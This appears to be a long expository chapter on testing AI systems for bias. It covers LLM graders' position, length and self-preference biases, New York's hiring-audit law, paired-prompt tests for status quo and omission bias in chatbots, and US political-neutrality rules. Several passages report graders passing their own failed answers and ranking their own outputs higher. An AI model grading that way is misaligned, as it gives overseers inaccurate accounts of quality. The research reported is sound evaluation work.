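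Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the order of the answers hardly affected language models released in 2026. It did affect all eight of the "typed decision models" they tested, a cheaper kind of grader that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their design is a good example for other testers. They sent the original prompts twice to measure how often a grader's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same, then subtracted that rate from the rate of change after a swap. If a grader reverses 12 per cent of its verdicts after a swap and 9 per cent after a plain repetition, only 3 percentage points are attributed to the order. They also decided to count an effect as a bias only if its whole confidence interval lay above 5 points.

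The way a tester reads the grader's verdict can also distort the result. Some testers save money by looking only at the probabilities for the first word fragment of the grader's reply. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs of answers for which the grader would not have started its reply with the verdict. When the answers swapped places, 89.7 per cent of the verdicts read from the first fragment reversed, compared with 47.5 per cent when the grader wrote its full reply.

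**Length and formatting.** Soumik asked the five graders to compare short answers with the same answers padded with filler, and plain text with the same text formatted with headings and bullet points. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter or plain one. A grader with no preference would score 0.

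| Grader | Padded answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs in the length test, the two small negative scores could be due to chance. The preference for formatting is much clearer, and people don't seem to share it to the same degree. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 per cent of the time.

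**Models' own output.** Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven gave them. Because this compares different models' rankings of the same answer, the answer's quality can't explain the gap.

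Two other measures of the same bias gave quite different impressions.

| Grader | Places higher than other graders put its answers | Score compared with other graders' (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

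GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers far higher than the other graders did, though its scores alone could suggest that it is hard on itself. A strict grader may give everyone low scores. The last column reflects both bias and the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put itself first, but the other graders usually put it first too, and Qwen's answers were weak enough to lose most comparisons even though Qwen favored them. A tester who chose among these measures after seeing the results could defend almost any conclusion.

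Hiding the models' names, the obvious form of blinding, did very little to reduce the bias. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The graders probably respond to a familiar style, which is still there when the names are hidden. Length mattered here too. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though longer answers may also have contained more useful information.

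Language models used as graders can favour their own answers even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains a comma. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it if it was their own. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, even though 97 per cent of its verdicts were right. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100.

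### What swapping and extra graders repair

Running each comparison in both orders stops a fixed preference for the first answer from helping either side. It also identifies the least reliable verdicts. For the four graders in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that reversed after the answers were swapped had matched the correct answer 47 to 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Verdicts that held matched it 60 to 69 per cent of the time, so even stable verdicts were often wrong.

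Testers usually record a reversed verdict as a tie. Soumik found that this practice raised all five graders' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on ordinary pairs of answers. But on pairs where one answer was clearly better and the other had superficial appeal, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

Using several graders from different companies dilutes each one's preference for its own output. If eight graders average their rankings, a bias of 1.22 places in one of them moves the average by about 0.15 places. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Like a panel of human raters, a panel of graders can't correct a fault its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that graders' ratings of how wordy a model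 was had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much graders' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

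9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The figure could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar graders the panel added. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas nine independent graders of the same quality should have reached about 94 per cent. All nine members of the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

A developer who uses a model to grade answers should therefore have people grade a random sample of the same answers and publish the model's error rate for each group of users. Overall agreement with people can hide opposite errors for different groups, as the average did for the delivery times.

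### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

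The law names the groups and the measure in advance, which is a strength. Auditors report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the figure that the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. For tools that give scores, they calculate this ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't cover age or disability.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools fall under it. But the published audits may well be the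 ones with favourable results.

Even so, 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This alone doesn't establish discrimination, since an audit contains many ratios and some groups are small. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of race, a group of 20 people compared with a much larger group will still have a ratio below 0.8 about 13 per cent of the time.

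Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50 per cent of the most selected group, so the published ratio is 0.8. Another 50 applicants are of unknown race. If all 50 belonged to the first group, the true ratio would be (40/150)/0.50, or 0.53, if the tool rejected them all, and (90/150)/0.50, or 1.2, if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Those bounds rest on an extreme assumption, but the figure was still 28 per cent when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

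The law also allows auditors to use invented test data when an employer has too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which tests nothing about the tool. Even so, one vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another firm declared in its audits that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

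The city did little to catch such problems. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

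The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and by November 2026 it had a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement may produce more audits and fewer omissions, but compliance still won't prove that a tool is unbiased, because an employer can meet the audit requirement while reporting an impact ratio of 0.5.

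## Testing a language model for human-like errors of judgement

New York's audits compare how software treats different groups of people. A company that calls its chatbot "unbiased" may instead mean that the chatbot's advice is free of human errors of judgement. An audit by sex and race can't test that claim, because a chatbot could give everyone the same bad advice. Testers have instead borrowed a method from psychology. They ask a language model pairs of questions like the two versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, often thousands of times.

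### Paired prompts

The tester writes two versions of a problem that differ only in one detail, which should not affect the answer, and gives each version to the model in a separate conversation.

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 90 of 100 patients survive the operation | 10 of 100 patients die from the operation |
| Anchor | "What share of the budget should we spend on this?" | The same question after "Should we spend more than 87 per cent?" |
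| Order | The cheaper flat comes first in the list | The cheaper flat comes second |
| Default | Two pension funds | The same two funds, one marked "default" |

Suppose a tester writes 200 policy questions, each in two versions. One version presents the policy as new and asks whether to adopt it. The other presents it as already in force and asks whether to keep it. The costs and benefits are the same in both versions.

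| | Supports the policy when new | Opposes it when new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it when existing | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Opposes it when existing | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The model gives the same verdict both times on 130 questions, and these don't help to show which way it leans. On the other 70 its verdict flips. If the model had no lean, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so about 35 should go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If b pairs flip one way and c flip the other, the statistic is

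(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 20)² / 70 = 12.9

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 12.9 or more about 3 times in 10,000. The model is therefore biased towards existing policies. It supports 55 per cent of them and 40 per cent of the new ones, a gap of 15 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 23).

If 35 pairs flip each way, the statistic is zero. The model still changes its verdict on more than a third of the questions, so it is too unstable to rely on, but it is not biased in either direction. Some of the flips may have nothing to do with the wording. The tester can estimate how many by sending identical prompts twice, as Lukassen and colleagues did with their graders. The tester should also count the flips separately for each subject, because opposite biases can cancel out, as the errors in the delivery times did.

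### Status quo bias in policy advice

In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published a large test of this kind, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. They put each of 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy to at least six of 11 models, for a total of 54,888 prompts.

Only the policy questions were strictly paired. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news report on the study, these questions came from 24 scenarios, which combined four topics, three kinds of user and two phrasings. Each scenario appeared with every whole-percentage trade-off from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Each of the six chatbots therefore received 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts, for a total of 28,800 answers.

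In one pair of questions, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advised against it. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it. Across all the pairs, the chatbots recommended going ahead with existing plans about 70 per cent of the time and with new ones 34 per cent. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

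The researchers also expressed the effect as an odds ratio of 7.5, which is easy to misread. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reported that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing. In fact they were about twice as likely, recommending going ahead in 70% of answers about existing plans and 34% of answers about new ones. Odds compare recommendations to go ahead with all other answers, so the odds are 70/30 and 34/66, and their ratio is about 4.5.

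The published figure is higher still, probably because the researchers compared similar cases before averaging. If support fell from 90 to 55 per cent on easy trade-offs and from 50 to 12 per cent on hard ones, the odds ratio would be over 7 for each kind, but the averages, 70 and 33.5 per cent, would give a ratio of only 4.6.

The 28,800 answers also come from a narrow set of scenarios. All the scenarios came from four topics, and a hundred versions of the turbine question that differ only in the percentage should not be counted as a hundred separate dilemmas. The chatbots showed no strong sign of status quo bias on recipes or home heating. They were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative.

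A defender of the chatbots could reply that an existing policy differs from a new one because people have adapted to the existing policy and repealing it costs money. A model might allow for this even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The tester can add a sentence to both versions saying that a change in either direction would cost nothing, and if the gap remains, the defence fails.

### Omission bias and the lean towards "no"

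Keeping a policy usually means doing nothing, so a preference for existing policies could be omission bias rather than status quo bias. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. *CogBias* (2026), which describes tests for several biases in language models, credits the psychologists Ritov and Baron with separating the two biases in experiments in 1992. A tester could ask a model about a policy that will lapse next month unless the government renews it. Status quo bias would favour renewing the policy, and omission bias would favour letting it lapse.

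*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people in three studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which their developers have since replaced. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more often than the people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) adds that this was true whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

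The second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people did not share. Rewording a question could therefore reverse the models' advice. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

A tester has to separate these two biases as well. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Should I report my colleague?" 30 per cent of the time, and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?" 50 per cent of the time. The user must do one or the other, so the two figures should add up to 100, but they add up to 80. The model therefore answers "no" about 10 points too often on each question. Its support for reporting is 30 per cent by the first question and 50 per cent by the second, or 40 per cent on average.

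That average doesn't establish omission bias, because keeping quiet might be the better choice. The tester needs another version with the same outcomes, in which the report goes out automatically unless the user stops it. If 60 per cent of the model's answers support letting the report go out, but only 40 per cent support sending it, the 20-point difference is omission bias.

The same problem affects the turbine example. "No" was the cautious answer whether the question was about adopting the pause or repealing it, so a model that always answered "no" would look strongly attached to the status quo. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) instead describes the question as whether to proceed with a plan. If that description is right, a lean towards "no" could not explain the gap. Anyone who repeats the study should ask both "Should we keep it?" and "Should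 we repeal it?"

### Testing many biases at once

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built one of the broadest sets of tests. They chose 30 biases common in management research and wrote a pair of templates for each. A language model filled in the details for 200 business scenarios, five times per scenario, which gave 1,000 pairs per bias and 30,000 in all. They ran these on 20 models, the best of which are from 2024, so the scores are outdated, but the method is still useful.

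Each pair gets a score between −1 and +1. In the most common case, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and is positive if the difference goes in the direction typical of people. Averaged over the 20 models, the score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for hindsight bias. Every model showed a significant bias on some of the tests. Neither size nor general ability clearly predicted how biased a model was.

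These scores are hard to compare with each other or with human results. If an anchor moves an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, the formula gives 10/20, or 0.5, but a move from 80 to 90 per cent gives 10/90, or about 0.11. A developer should publish the change in the original units alongside any such score.

Malberg and colleagues also included a baseline that chose its answers at random. Its average score was close to zero for every bias, but if we ignore the signs, its scores averaged 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the real models. The baseline is an extreme case of the unstable model with 35 flips each way. A low bias score is reassuring only if the model can do the task. The smallest version of Llama also looked relatively unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

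Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested more models on fewer biases. They worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios covering eight biases and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The answers fitted the human bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. A figure like this needs to be reported alongside the share of answers that moved the opposite way. In the worked example, 17.5 per cent of the unstable model's pairs flipped towards existing policies, but the model had no bias because another 17.5 per cent flipped away from them.

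### Models that act for their users

More recent tests look at agents, which are models that take actions such as searching or buying. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player chooses between baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to reveal a prize before choosing. A good player reveals enough prizes to find a valuable basket, but not so many that the points spent cancel out the gain.

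*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which the experimenters might mark one basket as the default, suggest a basket before or after the player chooses, or make some prizes cheaper to look at. People are sensitive to such nudges, but the models were more sensitive. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* lists fourteen models in the test, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

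Following a suggestion isn't always a mistake. If suggestions are usually right, a player who follows them can reasonably skip looking. A tester should therefore choose the suggested basket at random and tell the agent so, so that the agent has no good reason to prefer it.

The effect also appears outside this game. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several model families in agents that operate ordinary screens. The nudges it examines are common features of websites, not attacks. If a company claims its shopping agent chooses impartially, a checker can move the "recommended" badge from one product to another and count how many purchases move with it.

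### Where the errors come from

A model could pick up a bias when it learns from text written by people, or later, when developers tune it to answer questions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of these stages by swapping the tuning data of two openly published models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They chose these models because the original tuning had affected them differently. The table gives bias scores, again from −1 to +1.

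| Bias | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect: giving too much weight to a sure result | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias on invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

(Belief bias means judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.)

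Itzhak and colleagues tuned OLMo and T5 on both their own tuning data and each other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Across the 32 biases tested, models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the tuning data was not the main cause of the biases. On the first two biases in the table, most versions of OLMo kept their negative scores and most versions of T5 kept their positive ones, whichever data they were tuned on. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also had more similar scores when they shared the same pretraining.

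The resemblance was weak, however. On a measure where 1 means completely separate groups, the models scored 0.104 when grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by tuning data and 0.014 when grouped at random.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues reached a different conclusion, that tuning for chat probably causes both omission bias and the lean towards "no". The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but the untuned version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not.

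The two findings may be compatible. In the table, both models scored close to zero before tuning and much further from it afterwards. Pretraining may determine the direction of a model's bias, and tuning may bring that bias out. But untuned models are often bad at answering questions, and random answers average to zero, so the near-zero scores could reflect an inability to answer the questions rather than good judgement. The two studies also looked at different kinds of training. Itzhak and colleagues tuned small models on example answers, while developers of commercial chatbots usually train on raters' preferences as well.

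Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect these biases. A rater normally sees one version of a dilemma and may find the answer sensible, without knowing that the model would give the opposite advice if the user worded the question differently.

### Objections to the tests

The classic puzzles appear in many textbooks, so a model may solve them from memory and still make the same error on a new problem. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, warn that developers can train models on material resembling public tests, and that scores may then measure familiarity with the test. Testers can write new problems and keep them private, or alter a classic puzzle so that its well-known answer no longer follows. For example, a tester could ask whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or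 active in the feminist movement. Neither option includes the other, and her description favours the second, so a model that chooses "bank teller" is probably repeating the textbook answer.

An error that looks human may have a different cause. If "keep the policy" is always option A, for example, a model that prefers the letter A will appear to have status quo bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that the way earlier studies presented the options distorted the results, and that those studies' conclusions about models' moral judgements don't hold.

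The test should therefore vary these details too. With two orders, two sets of labels and two ways of asking the question, each version of a dilemma needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. A real status quo bias should appear in all eight, at least on average, whereas a model that prefers the letter A will switch to the other option when the order changes. Malberg and colleagues used a simpler precaution, reversing the order of the options in a random half of their tests. Neither design proves that the model makes the error for the same reason people do. The reason matters to someone who wants to correct the error, but a user who gets inconsistent advice is no better off if the cause differs from the human one.

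The remaining objection is that some of these "errors" are useful, which is also disputed for people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases often serve people well and that removing them from a model involves an ethical choice about which to keep. It suggests judging a bias by how well it performs in the world. A developer could do this for questions with known outcomes. If a model that sticks to established treatments recommends the right one more often than a model without that habit, the habit is worth keeping. The developer should then say that the model favours established treatments and not call it unbiased.

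### Human biases that models lack or reverse

Models don't reproduce every human bias. Malberg and colleagues found that two of the 30 biases they tested were strongly reversed on average. One was the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The other was status quo bias, since the 2024 models tended to prefer change in business decisions.

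This seems to contradict the Waterloo result, but the models, subjects and wording were all different. A manager who asks a chatbot about strategy may get the enthusiasm for change that is common in business writing, while a question about repealing a law may draw a more cautious answer. Nobody has tested that explanation. Until someone puts both sets of questions to the same models, it is too broad to claim either that chatbots have status quo bias or that they prefer change.

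Results also differ between models from the same company. GPT-4o averaged 0.00 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group, while the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 0.63. In Cheung and colleagues' first study, the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. This is not necessarily an improvement, because a user asking for negotiation advice may not want to concede everything.

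### What a clean result supports

If a model passes a paired test, the tester can say that one effect was absent, or too small to detect, in the wording tested and for that version of the model. How small depends on the number of pairs. With 35 flips each way in 200 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the bias runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points, so the test could have missed a bias of 5 points. To narrow the interval to 3 points either side, a tester would need about 1,500 pairs if the same share of them flipped. A supportable claim might read:

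> In September 2026 we put 1,500 new pairs of policy questions to version 4.1 of the assistant at its standard settings. Its support for existing policies differed from its support for identical new ones by less than 3 percentage points.

The version number matters because retraining can change the result. When Itzhak and colleagues tuned the same model on the same data with different seeds, some biases nearly vanished in one copy and were much larger in another. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend profiles that name the version and the field of use. The settings matter too, because hidden instructions that a company adds to its chatbot, such as "be cautious", may change the answers without retraining.

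A developer should therefore repeat the test after every update. This need not be expensive. Malberg and colleagues spent $793.55 running their models for the whole project, although newer models that reason at length before answering may cost more.

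## Testing a claim of political neutrality

A chatbot can give the same policy advice however the user words the question and still lean towards one party. A paired test for status quo bias won't reveal this, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. The US government now requires political neutrality in the language models it buys, so some vendors must defend a claim of neutrality to be paid.

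### What federal buyers ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets out two principles. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

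*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office known as M-26-04, directs agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and the memorandum mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

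The memorandum doesn't specify how to measure neutrality or how large a lean is acceptable. In *AI's Political Architecture*, on the site freesystems, the political economist Andrew Hall made the same complaint about the administration's effort in general.

Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. But a model can develop a political lean without anyone intending it. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters lean left and 40 per cent lean right, and that each prefers the answer closer to their own politics 70 per cent of the time. The left-leaning answer wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent of comparisons. In the idealised preference training described earlier, with a training strength of 10, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving the left-leaning answer 83 per cent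 of the time.

Nobody encoded that lean on purpose, so it may not violate the clause. An agency could argue that the principle also requires the model itself to be neutral, whatever the developer intended. The memorandum doesn't address the harder case of a developer who measured the lean and released the model anyway.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause under which a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause applies regardless of what causes the bias. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and fix any material bias at their own expense. The department can withhold payment if they don't.

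Taken literally, though, the clause contradicts itself, because it also requires accurate answers, and the accurate answer that vaccines don't cause autism disfavours a viewpoint. Contracting officers will presumably make an exception for factual errors, but the clause doesn't specify who decides what counts as an error.

### The FTC's proposal

The FTC may also hold companies to neutrality in products they sell to the public. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes how the law against deceptive practices applies to companies that market AI. The commission released the draft on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month.

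*FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains the proposal's reasoning. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for accurate and objective answers, and customers reasonably believe them. A company that secretly steers its system towards an ideological goal therefore deceives its customers, even if it is complying with a state law. Errors caused by technical limits generally don't count as deception. Disclosure may protect a company, but only if it is prominent enough to change what customers expect.

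This theory, like the order's clause on developers, concerns deliberate steering. A company whose model inherited a political lean would face greater legal risk from its own advertising, since Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, argued in the IntelliVision case that a seller who leaves "bias" undefined must substantiate its claim under every reasonable meaning of the word.

Critics disagree about how far the draft reaches. Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that its legal analysis covers only companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. A company could make its chatbot as progressive as it liked, as long as it didn't suggest otherwise. Moriarty objects that, under the draft, almost any marketing of AI as a problem-solving tool implies a promise of neutrality. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*,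 the FTC declined to treat a company's silence as deception because that idea would have had almost no limits.

In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue for the think tank TechFreedom that the distinction between claims and answers fails in practice, because the FTC can't judge a claim of objectivity without judging the answers, which the First Amendment protects. They point out that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have meant evaluating the news. They also quote the Supreme Court's 2024 statement that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". The draft admits in a footnote that the line between bias and neutrality "may be difficult to draw".

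This objection is strong against a slogan such as "fair and balanced" and weaker against a precise claim. If a company advertises that its chatbot refused left-wing and right-wing requests equally often in a published test, the FTC can count the refusals without deciding which side is right.

Other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the draft altogether. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government making itself the arbiter of truth. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to correct discrimination as ideological bias. If that reading is right, a lender could face a complaint for adjusting its model to equalise error rates between racial groups, although on Inside Privacy's account it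 could reduce the risk by disclosing the adjustment.

The draft also had some support. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a think tank's comment, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. Sayyed (2026) agreed that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception and cited the IntelliVision case among the precedents.

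The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. In August it issued a separate statement on disparate impact, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*.

### Five standards of neutrality

None of these rules tells a tester what a neutral answer looks like. At least five standards are available.

| Standard | What the tester compares | Main weakness |
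|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Answers to mirrored requests from opposite sides | The evidence may favour one side |
| Party midpoint | The model's position and the point halfway between the parties | The midpoint moves whenever a party does |
| Public opinion | The model's answers and a poll | Majorities can be wrong, and they differ between countries |
| Expert consensus | The model's answers and what specialists agree on | It can't settle questions of value |
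| Perceived slant | Ratings by people from each party | An inaccurate answer can seem neutral |

The midpoint between two parties is a weak test of neutrality because it moves when either party changes its position. If one party wants a tax of 20 per cent and the other wants 40, the midpoint is 30. If the second party then asks for 60, the midpoint rises to 40, and a chatbot that still recommends 30 now counts as leaning towards the first party.

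The same answer can also pass one standard and fail another. Take the question "Are humans the main cause of recent global warming?" Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that they are. Suppose that one party accepts this and the other says that nobody knows.

| Answer | By expert consensus | By party midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the evidence is very strong." | Neutral | Leans towards the first party |
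| "The evidence is mixed, and both views are reasonable." | Leans towards the second party | Neutral |

No wording satisfies both standards. The chatbot could add that the parties disagree, which is true and useful, but it would still have to say whether the evidence is strong. The first answer better fits the executive order's truth-seeking principle, but a contracting officer who took neutrality to mean a position midway between the parties would prefer the second.

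Expert consensus is less useful on a question like whether to abolish the death penalty. Criminologists can study whether executions deter murder, but they have no special authority on whether the state should ever kill. A tester therefore needs to separate factual questions from questions of value before choosing a standard, and should publish the classification, because people also disagree about which questions are factual.

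### Slant as users perceive it

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer left the judgement to users. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. The respondents compared answers in pairs and made about 180,000 assessments (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

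On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models and the second most in those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. On average, their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

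OpenAI's perceived slant was four times Google's, but the difference between their scores is a better guide than the ratio because Google's score is close to zero. Suppose the scores were 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.05 for Google, with a margin of error of 0.06 on Google's. Google's true score could then be 0.11, which would make the ratio less than two, or zero, which would make it undefined.

An Alibaba model produced an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and users thought it leaned left. When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, a Google model's answer included the strongest arguments on each side and the fact that states remain divided. Users found such answers less slanted and trusted them more.

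Hall accepts that perception is an imperfect standard, because an accurate answer can still seem slanted. The questions in this study mostly concerned values, which limits the problem, but on the global warming question a model could improve its rating by becoming less accurate. Hall and colleagues planned to test questions with clear factual answers next.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models in late 2025. Both used a language model as the grader and concentrated on US politics.

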